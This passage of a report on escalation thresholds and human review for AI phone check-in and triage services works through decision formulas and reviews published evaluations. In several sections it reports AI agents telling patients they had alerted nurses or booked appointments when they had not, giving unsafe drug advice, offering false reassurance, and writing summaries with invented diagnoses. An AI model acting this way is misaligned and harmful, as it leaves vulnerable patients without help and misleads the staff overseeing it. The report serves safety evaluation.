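Call the probability that someone is in trouble p. If the service escalates and the person really is in trouble, it gains a benefit B, which is the difference between how things turn out with the response and without it. If the person is fine, the service pays a cost C. The expected gain from escalating is therefore

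p × B − (1 − p) × C

and it is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Pauker and Kassirer brought this kind of rule into medicine with *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B, the benefit of helping someone in trouble, to C, the harm of a false alarm. If B is 19 times C, the threshold is a 5% chance that the person is in trouble.

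The same rule can be used to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a service that escalates only when an emergency is more likely than not treats a missed emergency as no worse than an unnecessary phone call.

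A language model's score of 0.8, or its label "urgent", can't be used as a probability in the formula until somebody has compared such scores or labels with what happened to people. Staff can make a rough estimate of p by grouping past calls by answer. If 200 people said they were more breathless than usual and 12 of them needed treatment, p for that answer is about 6%.

### Estimating B and C

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, rewrite the threshold in a form that is easier to fill in. In this report's symbols it becomes

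threshold = C / (M × R)

M is the harm the person would suffer if nobody responded, and R is the share of that harm the response prevents. The two versions agree because B is already net of the cost of the response, so M × R equals B + C.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that an untreated deterioration is 100 times as bad as phoning someone who turns out to be fine.

| Response to a flag | Share of harm prevented (R) | Threshold |
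|---|---|---|
| A nurse who can change treatment phones the same day | 40% | 2.5% |
| The same nurse phones three days later | 10% | 10% |
| Someone advises seeing a doctor, a week later | 1% | 100% |

A slower response therefore calls for fewer escalations, because a late phone call disturbs a well person just as much as a prompt one but helps a sick person far less. In the last row, even a certain case barely justifies the effort of phoning, and the manager should speed up the response before adjusting anything else. Similarly, studies of one hospital sepsis alert system suggest that its benefit may depend on how promptly clinicians confirm and act on the alert, according to the review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*.

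A manager can estimate M from what happened to people the service missed, or from the usual-care group of a trial in similar people. R should come from trials of a comparable response. For hospital admissions after a check-in call, the trials suggest that R is near zero. For someone lying on the floor after a fall, R could be large if help comes within the hour.

C includes staff time, the worry that the call causes, the chance that a well person ends up in hospital (as seems to have happened with DOT-HF's alarm), and the people who stop answering because they are tired of false alarms. Some of these have no price, so it is easier to ask responders, "How many people who are fine would you phone to find one who isn't?" An answer of 30 means a threshold of about 3%. The people on the list should answer the question too, since they are the ones who will be disturbed. Djulbegovic and colleagues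 include a multiplier for how much a particular person minds the harms of acting, so someone who dreads strangers at the door can have a higher threshold for a home visit than a neighbour with the same symptoms.

These answers will vary. If they range from 10 to 100, the threshold lies between 1% and 9%, and the manager should check how many flags each end would produce.

### A worked example with limited staff

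In this invented example, an agent calls 1,000 people in a week, and 10 of them are deteriorating. The supplier offers a strict setting and a loose one. Staff can handle 160 flags a week and take them in no particular order.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |
| True flags | 7 | 9 |
| False flags | 99 | 396 |
| All flags | 106 | 405 |
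| People in trouble whom staff reach | 7 | about 3.6 |

With the loose setting, staff get to only 160 of the 405 flags, or 40%, and so to 40% of the nine true cases. The loose setting therefore helps about half as many people as the strict one, even though it detects more. It would help more people only if staff could handle more than 315 flags a week.

Even with unlimited staff, the loose setting would be hard to justify. It adds 299 flags to find two more people, so each extra flag has a 0.7% chance of being right. By the formula, that is worthwhile only if finding one person is worth almost 150 false alarms. The formula applies only to the flags that a looser setting adds. The average for all the loose setting's flags is three times higher, at 2.2% (9 in 405), but it is misleading because most of the true flags would have appeared without the looser setting.

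Developers often choose a threshold by a statistical rule that leaves out all of this. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model tuned with the F1 score, which balances the share of events caught against the share of alerts that are correct. At that setting, the model raised about three false alerts for every true one and caught only 26.6% of the patients who deteriorated. Whether that threshold is a good one depends on B and C, which the F1 score doesn't include. The paper notes that the right threshold depends on the setting and on the consequences of each kind of error.

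### Ranking the flags

If the software can put the most likely cases first, staff start with the 106 flags from the strict setting and find seven people. They then have time for 54 of the other 299 flags, where they find another 0.4 people on average. The loose setting therefore reaches about 7.4 people, compared with 3.6 when staff take flags in random order.

With a ranked list, staff start at the top and stop when they run out of time or when p falls below C/(B + C), whichever comes first. On quiet days, they still need the threshold to know when other work is a better use of their time than the next flag.

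Risk rankings are imperfect in practice, so relying on them to make up for a badly chosen threshold is unwise. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulated sepsis alerts that competed for the time of one physician assistant. When capacity was low, thresholds that ignored it lost up to half of the achievable benefit, even though the simulation gave some priority to riskier patients. A threshold calculated for the available capacity performed close to the best possible, whether or not the physician assistant prioritised riskier patients.

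The number of patients staff can review can change which software is best. *Partial VOROS* (2025) compared three established warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut, where 4.6% of patients went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. When staff could review few patients, NEWS2 was best if most alerts had to be right, while the Rothman Index found more of the patients in danger if staff tolerated more false alarms. The older NEWS score was best once staff could review more than 5% of cases. A buyer should therefore tell suppliers how many alerts a week the team can handle and ask how many true cases each product would find within that number.

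### When to add staff instead of raising the threshold

A manager with more flags than staff can handle can raise the threshold or find more responders. In the worked example, suppose staff could handle only 60 flags a week, at 10 minutes each. With the strict setting, they would reach four of the seven people it detects. Handling another 46 flags would reach the other three, at about 15 flags, or two and a half hours of work, per person. Moving to the loose setting after that would take about 150 flags, or 25 hours, for each further person found. A service that would accept 30 false calls to find one real case should add the staff time to handle all the strict setting's flags, but should not move to the loose setting.

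Each week, it helps to record both the threshold from the formula and the probability at which staff ran out of time. If the formula gives 3% and staff stopped at 8%, the cases in between are people whom the service considers worth phoning but didn't phone. A manager can use the number of these people to argue for a bigger budget. Raising the threshold to 8% instead would remove the backlog from the records without helping anyone in it.

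Capacity is also rarely as fixed as it looks in a staffing table. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) compares a hospital that has exactly three intensive-care beds with one that can also convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. The convertible beds recover some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm that uses one wastes more resources. An outreach service could similarly arrange to borrow a duty social worker or pay overtime, with a higher threshold for using this extra capacity. The paper's method lets a manager calculate the effect of such limits before launch.

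### TIM-HF3 and HeartLogic

The German TIM-HF3 study sets its threshold by workload. According to *An artificial intelligence (AI)-based approach to post-hoc vital signs processing*, the algorithm ranks patients with heart failure each day and flags only those at highest risk for a doctor to assess. The study aims for doctors to assess about 30% of patients on any day, while still assessing at least 95% of those hospitalised for heart failure at some point in the week before admission.

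The target comes from a simulation by Hinrichs and colleagues on 195 patients, in which reviewing the top-ranked third each day covered 95% of admissions. Random selection would do almost as well, since a doctor who reviewed a random third of patients each day would see 94% of them at least once in seven days (1 − (2/3)⁷). Reviewing a third each day in rotation would cover everyone.

The score is more useful when time is short. Reviewing only the top 10% each day covered 81.4% of admissions, about 10 percentage points more than the rules used in TIM-HF2. Random selection would have covered 52%, and a ten-day rotation 70%. This comparison slightly understates the score's value, because the score tends to pick patients on days when something looks wrong and a doctor is more likely to find something to treat. For the same reason, the share of patients reviewed is a weak measure of success. TIM-HF3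 also compares the flags with the interventions doctors made, which is more informative. But it applies the algorithm after the fact to patients who joined in 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether patients stay safe when doctors skip the other 70%.

HeartLogic, an algorithm in some implanted defibrillators, raises alerts far less often. It combines the device's measurements into an index, and staff contact the patient when the index reaches 16. *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients* (Gandjbakhch, Jacon and colleagues, 2025) covers 309 people followed for a year at ten French centres. There were 406 alerts, or 1.33 per patient per year, and doctors changed treatment after 39.6% of them. A centre with 500 such patients would get about 13 alerts a week, compared with 900 at the HERMeS rate.

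With so few alerts, 8 of the 24 unplanned admissions for heart failure came without one. In 14 of the other 16, the patient was admitted even though doctors had already changed their drugs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many admissions the alerts prevented. Its workload figures are more useful than its benefit figures, and they apply to a sensor inside the chest. A check-in call that raised so few flags would probably miss many more admissions.

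### Sentinel, an AI agent that sorts home readings

Language models can instead set the threshold case by case, using the person's medical history. The US company AnsibleHealth built Sentinel, an agent that sorts readings from home blood-pressure cuffs, oxygen meters and scales. For each reading, it looks up the patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings and recent hospital stays, then assigns one of four levels. An emergency requires contact within 60 minutes, an urgent case within 24 hours and a "monitor" case within 14 days, while the fourth level requires no action.

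In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three of six clinicians graded each reading, and the majority grade counted as correct for the 467 readings that had one. Sentinel correctly labelled 23 of the 24 emergencies, a sensitivity of 95.8%, though with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 79%. It also labelled 33 other readings as emergencies, so only 41% of its emergency labels were right.

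The company's reported 85.7% specificity comes from a broader test of whether Sentinel could separate emergencies and urgent cases from everything else. The table compares Sentinel on that test with two simpler systems, one that applied fixed limits to the readings and one that compared each reading with the patient's own readings from the previous 30 days.

| | Real cases flagged (of 104) | False flags (of 363) | Flags that were right |
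|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 | 64% |
| Fixed limits | 102 | 148 | 41% |
| Patient's own last 30 days | 19 | 22 | 46% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that Sentinel has the best balance, but that depends on the threshold. The fixed limits found 10 more real cases than Sentinel but raised 96 more false flags, so they are the better choice for a service whose threshold is below about 9% and whose staff can handle all 250 flags. If staff can handle only 144 flags and take them in no special order, they would reach about 59 real cases with the fixed limits, compared with all 92 that Sentinel flagged.

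The system based on each patient's last 30 days of readings failed because it treated chronically bad readings as normal. Check-in questions that cover only change have the same weakness.

Sentinel also recognised more emergencies than individual clinicians did, 39 of 40 compared with 24 (60%). Kim and colleagues compared each clinician with the two others who had graded the same reading, when those two agreed. But the clinicians were grading old readings on a screen, typically in 7 to 28 seconds each, and nobody's safety depended on the result. They agreed with one another only 60% of the time and with their own earlier grades 76% of the time, so the grades used as correct answers are uncertain. Nobody checked those grades against what happened to the patients afterwards.

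AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and its chief executive and the six clinicians co-wrote the paper. Two physicians re-examined the 17 cases in which Sentinel had been most alarmist and, after discussion, decided that none was a plain false alarm. They could read Sentinel's reasoning while judging, which may have swayed them. The paper describes no similar review of the 38 cases that Sentinel had rated too low.

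In the worked example of 1,000 people with 10 in trouble, an agent this accurate would raise about 151 flags, just within the staff's capacity, and find almost nine of the ten. But nobody has shown that a check-in agent is this accurate. Sentinel had a measurement and a full medical record for every case, and an agent phoning on behalf of a council may have neither.

### Response times and separate thresholds

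One threshold can't serve every kind of trouble, because B falls within minutes for a heart attack and over weeks for someone who is slowly eating less. The table gives a suggested starting point for a check-in service. Its percentages are illustrative, and the service should replace them with its own.

| Kind of trouble | Example | Response | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Severe chest pain, or unable to get up from the floor | Agent connects the person to the emergency number and alerts staff at once | Below 1% |
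| Suicide risk | Any mention of wanting to die or of self-harm | A trained person joins the call or phones straight away | None: every mention counts |
| Worse over days | More breathless than last week | Nurse phones the same day | About 3% |
| Slow decline | Eating less and going out less for several weeks | Weekly review, then a visit | About 10% |

A time limit for responding to readings commits staff to a workload. Sentinel put 63 of the 500 readings in its emergency level. Kim and colleagues estimate the system's cost for an organisation with 1,000 readings a day, which at that rate would have to contact about 126 patients a day, each within an hour. An hour is far too long to wait during a heart attack, so in an emergency the agent has to direct the person to help during the call. The 24-hour limit has some support for problems that build over days, because Kim and colleagues cite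 a 2014 meta-analysis of heart-failure monitoring in which mortality was lowest where staff acted within a day of a change in the readings.

An outreach service can seek more information before choosing between doing nothing and sending help. Pauker and Kassirer derived a low threshold above which a doctor should order a test, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. For an outreach service, the test is usually a phone call from a person. Because a call takes few resources, its threshold can be very low, while the threshold for sending an ambulance or a police officer stays much higher. A service that confuses the two will either frighten people by sending strangers to their doors or fail to follow up on worrying answers.

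Suicide risk doesn't fit the formula well, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attempt from a phone answer, so it is safer to escalate on the statement itself. False alarms from figures of speech, like those in Gyeonggi, are no reason to make the agent less sensitive, because a short, unnecessary conversation does little harm. The trained person who phones to follow up should decide whether anything more is needed, and should involve the police only if there is immediate danger. If nobody trained is on duty in the evening, the agent shouldn't ask about mood then, and it should always be able to give a crisis line number.

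Repeated calls to detect slow decline can produce many false flags. Someone called twice a week gets 104 calls a year. At a specificity of 95%, a person who is perfectly well would be falsely flagged about five times a year, and 500 such people would produce 50 false flags a week. If the agent flagged decline only after the same answer on two calls in a row, and if errors were independent, each person would be falsely flagged about once every four years. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because errors tend to recur. Waiting for the second call would delay a flag by three or four days, which is acceptable for a change that takes weeks but not for chest pain.

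### Rules that bypass the model

Some cases should reach a person whatever the estimated probability. Hinrichs and colleagues recommend two such rules for their own score. Staff should give priority to people who have just joined or just left hospital, and nobody should go longer than a set number of days without a review, however stable the score says they are. A check-in service needs at least three more:

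- The person asks for a human to call.
- The person says something on a short written list, such as chest pain, a fall with an injury, having no food or medicine, or being afraid of someone in the house.
- A relative, neighbour or member of staff is worried.

These rules should only add cases, and the model should not be able to cancel any of them. They also take up responders' time. If 20 people on the list leave hospital each week and each gets a 15-minute call, the responders have five fewer hours a week for everything else.

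Escalation rules work better with numerical limits than with words alone. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) instructs its model to alert only for severe deterioration and to ignore mild abnormalities and speculative risks, and it sets exact limits, such as an oxygen saturation below 88%. Sentinel's instructions relied on words alone. They told the agent to choose "emergency" if an immediate danger was uncertain but possible, but in explaining one case, the agent described the rule as requiring a probable danger, which is a much higher threshold. The instructions also forbade escalating a case solely because nobody had been in touch with the patient lately, yet such gaps in contact featured in about 15 of the agent's 105 over-cautious ratings.

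For a phone call, an exact rule might be "cannot walk to the front door today, but could last week". Staff can check afterwards whether the agent followed it, which they can't do with "seems significantly worse".

### When nobody answers

An unanswered call is the hardest flag to set a threshold for because there is no answer to interpret. Most people who don't pick up are in the garden or at the shops, but a few have fallen or collapsed.

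*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean programme in which a smart speaker in each person's home asked simple questions every day. The system flagged anyone who didn't respond for three days, though people could choose a different interval. Staff at the public health centre reviewed the flags on working days and phoned the person or a caregiver.

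Three days is a long time to wait for help after a fall. If a person responded on Tuesday and fell that night, the system would flag the silence on Friday, and if staff had already gone home, nobody would phone until Monday. The programme also had a voice command that connected people to a control room staffed day and night. It went off three times in six months, each time because the speaker had misheard something. None of the 100 participants had an emergency that called for it, so the pilot can't show whether either safeguard works.

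Participants in that programme answered nearly all of its five AI phone calls, but the researchers had excluded 128 people with poor hearing and 59 with cognitive impairment, and another 250 had refused to take part. When people did miss a call, it was mainly because the connection failed or the software could not confirm who was speaking. A service should check for such faults before concluding that something is wrong with the person. If 30 people in one village miss the same morning's call, a phone line fault is the most likely explanation, although it would also leave them unable to call for help.

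Easier steps, taken in the right order, reduce how often the most demanding step is needed. In another hypothetical example, 100 people miss a morning call, and one of them has fallen and can't reach the phone.

| Step | Time since the missed call | People still unaccounted for | Chance that each is in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed call | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| After two more tries | 2 hours | 30 | 3% |
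| After phoning a named contact | 3 hours | 10 | 10% |

At that point, staff or a neighbour with a key should visit all ten homes. Nine of the visits will be unnecessary. At 45 minutes each, the ten visits take seven and a half hours, compared with 75 hours if staff had gone straight to all 100 homes, but the person on the floor waits three hours longer. Visiting at the last step is worthwhile if finding that person matters more than avoiding nine unnecessary visits, and most people would say it does.

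The second contact must have seen or spoken to the person that day. "She's always out on Tuesdays" is a guess, and accepting it would take her off the list even if she hadn't gone out this Tuesday. If the person has agreed to it, staff should also ask the local hospital whether it has admitted them. Morning calls leave time to finish all the steps in daylight.

The harm from a false visit varies a great deal. A neighbour who knocks and finds someone in the garden loses ten minutes. If police break down a door while the owner is at a daughter's house, the owner is frightened, has to pay for repairs, and may leave the service. A key holder or a key safe reduces this harm more than any adjustment to the software, and an easy way to say "I'm away until Sunday" prevents many false visits. After each false visit, someone should ask the person whether the calls come at a bad time.

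The threshold for a visit should also depend on how often the person normally misses calls. Suppose that on any given day one person in 1,000 is in trouble and unable to answer. If someone who normally misses 2% of calls misses today's, there is about a 5% chance that they are in trouble. For someone who normally misses 40%, the chance is about 0.25%. The first person needs a quick follow-up, but almost every visit to the second after a missed call would be unnecessary.

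But this reasoning gives the least protection to people who rarely answer, who in Jeongeup tended to be poorer and frailer. For them, a missed call is almost no evidence that something is wrong, whatever the threshold. They need regular visits, calls from someone they know, or a sensor that doesn't depend on the phone.

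## Deciding which calls a person must review, and what goes wrong when nobody does

An escalation threshold only works on calls that the software has interpreted correctly. It won't catch a misrecognized symptom, an alert that never went out, or advice the agent shouldn't have given. Calls with these problems look ordinary in the records, so a person has to check for them. How much checking a service needs depends on what can go wrong and how soon anyone would otherwise notice.

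### PatientAgentBench: agents tested on simulated patients

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used an AI system to play patients talking to a health agent that could book appointments, request prescriptions and message a doctor. The team ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. Two AI graders scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and a score of 3 was a pass.

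| Quality | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | 56% | 99% |
| Triage (asking enough, then recommending the right level of care) | 32% | 88% |
| Workflow accuracy (carrying out tasks correctly) | 58% | 98% |

The graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the ten models tested and came first and second. Clinicians who rescored 75 of the conversations usually gave scores within a point of the graders' and tended to be more lenient on safety. The large gap between the best and worst models is therefore more reliable than the order at the top. The simulated patients also started each conversation because they wanted something, while a check-in call interrupts someone who may not want anything.

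A phone service might not use one of the top models in the table, because callers won't wait for a slow one. In *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a report by the US company Hippocratic AI, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) reported that several leading models took 2 to 22 seconds to begin answering, compared with 0.4 seconds for the company's own model. A buyer should ask for test results from the model that will answer the phone.

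### A missed disclosure

Someone might say "bit tight in the chest, but never mind", and the agent might go on to ask about lunch. If it then doesn't flag the call and writes a cheerful summary, nobody may notice the mistake until the person needs an ambulance two days later.

In PatientAgentBench, agents running on all ten models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with a complicated medical history asked for something routine, such as a repeat prescription, because they often handled the request without asking any clinical questions. Triage scores also fell when the simulated patient was terse, stoic or sceptical. Many people who get check-in calls are terse, as the call records from Jeongeup showed.

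Chatbots can also notice a danger and fail to ask about it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Only 4 of the 270 ratings faulted a chatbot for missing a possible suicide risk, but 144 judged the chatbot potentially very harmful because it never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in immediate danger. A fixed follow-up question would prevent most of these failures if a trained person is on duty to respond to the answer.

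Published figures for how often AI systems underrate emergencies vary widely with the test. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underrated more than half of the emergencies in a set of 60 scenarios. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced that result to 33 of 64 responses on four of the scenarios, and tested six other models on those four scenarios. The six models underrated 17% of the emergencies under the original exam-style instructions and 50% when they answered in ordinary prose. Every underrated prose answer advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less than an emergency.

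An outreach agent has the same problem, because software must categorize each conversation before staff see it. Reviewers should therefore check the category against the recording.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest miss rate, but it also used the easiest test. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), and each message contained every relevant fact, in a median of 564 words. People on check-in calls often give a word or two at a time, so a phone agent will probably miss more. The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 misses, so a service can't use stated confidence to choose which calls to review.

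The cheapest safeguard is to have a nurse listen to the last few calls with anyone on the list who dies, goes into hospital or needs an ambulance. This finds missed disclosures far faster than listening to calls at random, but only if the service hears about the event.

### False reassurance

An agent can detect a danger sign and still tell the person not to worry. In one asthma scenario described by Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. A reassured person may delay seeking help, which is the harm Tele-HF's investigators feared. That person is also unlikely to complain and may even rate the call highly.

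AI systems can also fail to direct people to crisis lines. ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they meant to harm themselves. In PatientAgentBench, the most common safety failure was leaving out a crisis number, which accounted for nearly all of the best models' rare outright safety failures.

A fixed rule, not the model, should play the crisis number whenever certain words occur. The service can also ban phrases such as "that's nothing to worry about" and have the agent remind people when a nurse will read their answers and what to do if things get worse before then.

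### An agent that says it has alerted a nurse when it has not

Language models act on other systems through tool calls, which are commands such as booking an appointment or sending an alert. A model can write "I've let the nurse know" without sending the alert. The weakest model in PatientAgentBench, Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported bookings and prescription requests it had not made. The strongest models did not do this, but some repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when the system had booked 3 July. GPT-OSS-120B was also weak overall but rarely invented actions, so a buyer can't infer this fault from overall performance and has to test for it directly.

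On a check-in call, a false promise to contact someone is worse than no promise, because the person stops trying to get help. The recording sounds perfect, so finding the fault requires comparing the call with the alert log, which ordinary software can do for every call. The software looks for an alert matching each promise and shows staff any promise without one. The agent should also wait for a receipt from the alert system before telling the person that a message has been sent. Hippocratic AI does something similar for appointments, checking during the call that the booking exists.

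### Wrong advice, and wrong records

Agents usually give bad advice when a person asks something outside the script. In PatientAgentBench, Qwen3-Next-80B told simulated patients to pause metformin, a diabetes drug, or to stop methotrexate, which treats arthritis and some cancers, without telling them to check with a clinician. A check-in agent should answer questions about medicines only from approved text and pass the rest to a nurse or pharmacist.

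Errors can also enter the record of the call. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, described a London patient who was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-written summary wrongly said he had diabetes. The summary also gave a made-up hospital address. NHS officials called it a one-off human error. A person who checks only summaries will approve a plausible false one, so some reviews have to start with the call audio.

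### The wrong person, or a voicemail

If a patient's husband answers and says everything is fine, or the software transcribes a voicemail greeting as an answer, the service records the patient as well without having spoken to her. It may also have told someone else about her illness. The usual signs of these errors are very short calls and a sudden change of voice.

AI agents often have trouble reaching the right person. In one Hippocratic AI programme for 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results, the agent connected with 46% and finished the conversation with 25%. In another, which monitored blood pressure in older people with kidney disease, 11.9% of calls were verified, and a welcome call raised that to 30.5%.

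The agent should check who is speaking. If a call goes to voicemail, it should leave only a name and number and record the call as missed. People who can't complete a call also need another way to make contact. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, reported that UK patients complained an AI receptionist couldn't understand them, and that some had given up on seeing a doctor.

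### A flag sent to an unstaffed inbox

If a nurse changes jobs and flags keep going to the old address, the supplier's dashboard can still show every one as delivered. Even under the research conditions of the OptiLink-HF trial, a quarter of flags never reached a doctor.

American billing data suggest that monitoring without a response may be common. *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed* (2024), a report by the Inspector General of the US health department, covers Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. It found that about 43% of the people who got remote monitoring did not receive all three of its parts. According to MedTech Dive, 28% had no education or help with setting up, 23% had no recorded device, and 12% had no treatment management. The 12%, roughly 68,000 of more than 570,000 people, matter most here because the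 missing treatment management suggests that clinics collected their readings without using them to manage their care.

These figures count missing bills. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that a practice can't bill for a device it didn't buy, so some patients without a recorded device may have had one. This doesn't explain the missing bills for treatment management, although some of those patients may not have needed monitoring.

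Use of remote monitoring has kept growing. Nearly a million Medicare patients received it in 2024, and payments passed $500 million, according to the Inspector General's office (HHS OIG, 2025). The agency that runs Medicare has carried out one of the report's five recommendations, to educate providers about billing. The other four remain open, with updates due in March 2027. In January 2026 the agency also reminded providers about correct use (PALTmed, 2026).

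A commissioner can avoid paying for unanswered flags by tying payment to how quickly a person records a response. Deputies and time limits help only if the alerts are delivered, and a test flag sent every morning will show whether anyone is reading the inbox.

### Needless police and ambulance visits

AI systems tend to treat mild cases as urgent. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots misjudged the urgency of 786 of 1,674 cases, and they rated 763 of those as too urgent. They correctly rated only a fifth of the cases that needed an appointment within a week. If software like this could send the police without a person's review, it would frighten many people who needed only an appointment.

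Too many alarms also wear out staff. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that vague alerts from a wearable monitor often led to nothing. Managers will see the problem in complaints, people leaving the service and the share of visits that found nobody in trouble. A member of staff, not the agent, should decide whether to send anyone to a home uninvited.

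### A vendor outage

When the system stops calling, it also stops raising flags, so an outage looks the same as a day with no problems. CHAT-AF lost its calls altogether when another company bought its supplier, but a failure lasting one morning is easier to miss.

The service needs an alarm that compares the number of calls completed with the number due by a certain hour, and that doesn't run on the supplier's system. Staff also need a current copy of the call list. Phoning 500 people at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, so the manager should mark in advance the 50 or so people whom staff will phone first. Those calls take about four hours.

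### A model update that changes every call at once

A human team changes gradually, but a software update reaches everyone on the list the same day. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions of four model families. The newer Gemini Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate overall but caught one fewer of the 28 emergencies. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate but caught two more. Differences of one or two cases may be chance, but higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection of emergencies.

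Hippocratic AI reports that the share of connected calls its agents escalated fell abruptly, from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August, after a new version was introduced. That is a drop from 340 to 77 escalations per 10,000 connected calls. The company reports that escalation errors also fell, so most of the 263 calls no longer escalated may have been false alarms. A hospital could confirm this only by reviewing a sample of the kinds of call that the old version escalated and the new one did not.

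Small changes to instructions count as updates too. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in none of 25 attempts when Fraile Navarro and colleagues required a letter as the answer, and in all 25 when they allowed prose. The contract should require notice of any change to the model, its instructions or the speech software. The supplier should first try each change on a small share of calls and have a person review all of them.

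### Hippocratic AI's 306,965 test calls

The largest safety evaluation of a phone agent comes from the company that sells it, Hippocratic AI. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 6,527 US clinicians, nearly all nurses, posed as patients in 306,965 test conversations with the agent. The clinicians flagged anything that worried them, the company's nurses checked the flagged concerns and graded their severity, and doctors decided the hard cases.

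Over four versions, the share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.89% to 0.08%, and advice that risked severe harm or death fell to zero. The reported score for a newer version, Polaris 4, is 99.9%.

These results are good evidence that repeated testing by clinicians makes an agent safer, but weaker evidence of how safe it is for vulnerable people, because nurses playing patients can describe symptoms clearly and will recognise bad advice. Reviewers in the later tiers also examined only what the first tier had flagged, so nobody reviewed errors that the caller missed.

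The company's documents don't fully agree either. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) gives the first version, Polaris 1.0, a score of 96.79%, while a table in the 2026 report gives it 93.23%. The documents also differ on the number of clinicians and the final score.

The final version made no severe errors, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of up to about one in 21,000 calls. The width of the confidence interval around 99.58% implies about 64,000 calls to that version, and at a rate of one in 21,000, the chance of seeing no severe errors in that many calls would be about 5%. Over the 10 million patient calls that the company reports, that rate would mean about 470 severe errors.

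The overall score is also a poor measure of how well an agent escalates calls. If only 1% of calls need escalation, an agent that never escalates handles 99% of them correctly. Polaris 4's escalation error rate was 0.07%. If that is a share of all calls, there was about one error for every 11 escalations.

The company had people check every form field for a random 2.5% sample of live calls. They corrected at least one field in about 0.5% of calls, and speech recognition or system setup caused the errors in 60% of the faulty calls. Randomly sampling real calls is the right method, but checking forms doesn't reveal symptoms that nobody recorded. The company's website, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, advertises zero incidents of harm in more than 323 million interactions, but that count can include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

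### The case for dropping review and the case for keeping it

Review costs money that could pay for more calls. At WellSpan Health, a Pennsylvania health system, Hippocratic AI's agent talks to patients for 850 hours a week, which the company equates to the work of 28 full-time call-centre staff. Listening to every call would take about 28 more people. Bhimani reports that more than 95% of Hippocratic AI's patient calls run on "auto-pilot".

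AI callers also reach people when staff can't. A hospital in Arkansas told Manila Bulletin that it needed to phone several hundred patients within two hours each evening without paying overtime. In *Safety in action*, Bhimani describes a 65-year-old woman who mentioned chest pain when an agent rang. The agent passed the call to a nurse at once, and the woman went into hospital. The story comes from the agent's seller, but symptoms can't be caught on calls that are never made. Because the nurse was essential to the outcome, the case supports leaving routine calls unreviewed only where someone is ready to take the urgent ones.

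Reviewers are also unreliable. Someone who has heard 200 ordinary calls may not listen closely to the 201st. The clinicians who graded Sentinel's readings agreed with their own earlier grades only 76% of the time. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated answers to follow-up questions without knowing who had written them. They rated an AI system's answers above those of other doctors, who had been handling 40 to 60 inquiries a shift.

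A person with authority can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) records a Nevada nurse's account of an AI sepsis alert that called for intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient. The nurse objected that the fluid could be dangerous, and a doctor ordered a different treatment.

AI graders can't yet replace human reviewers. Guan and colleagues found that automated scores diverged from doctors' preferences. Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected 24 mostly difficult answers, and their two AI graders agreed on only 13 of them.

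Listening to every routine call indefinitely is a waste, as critics of review say, but that is a reason to choose calls better. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a service for people with Parkinson's disease, a separate AI model screened every conversation. People read in full the ones it flagged and any that had drawn negative feedback, and neurologists decided the critical cases. An outreach service can do the same and also review a random sample of the remaining calls to catch what the screening model misses.

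### How many calls to audit

Suppose a reviewer listens to n randomly chosen unflagged calls and finds no serious error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

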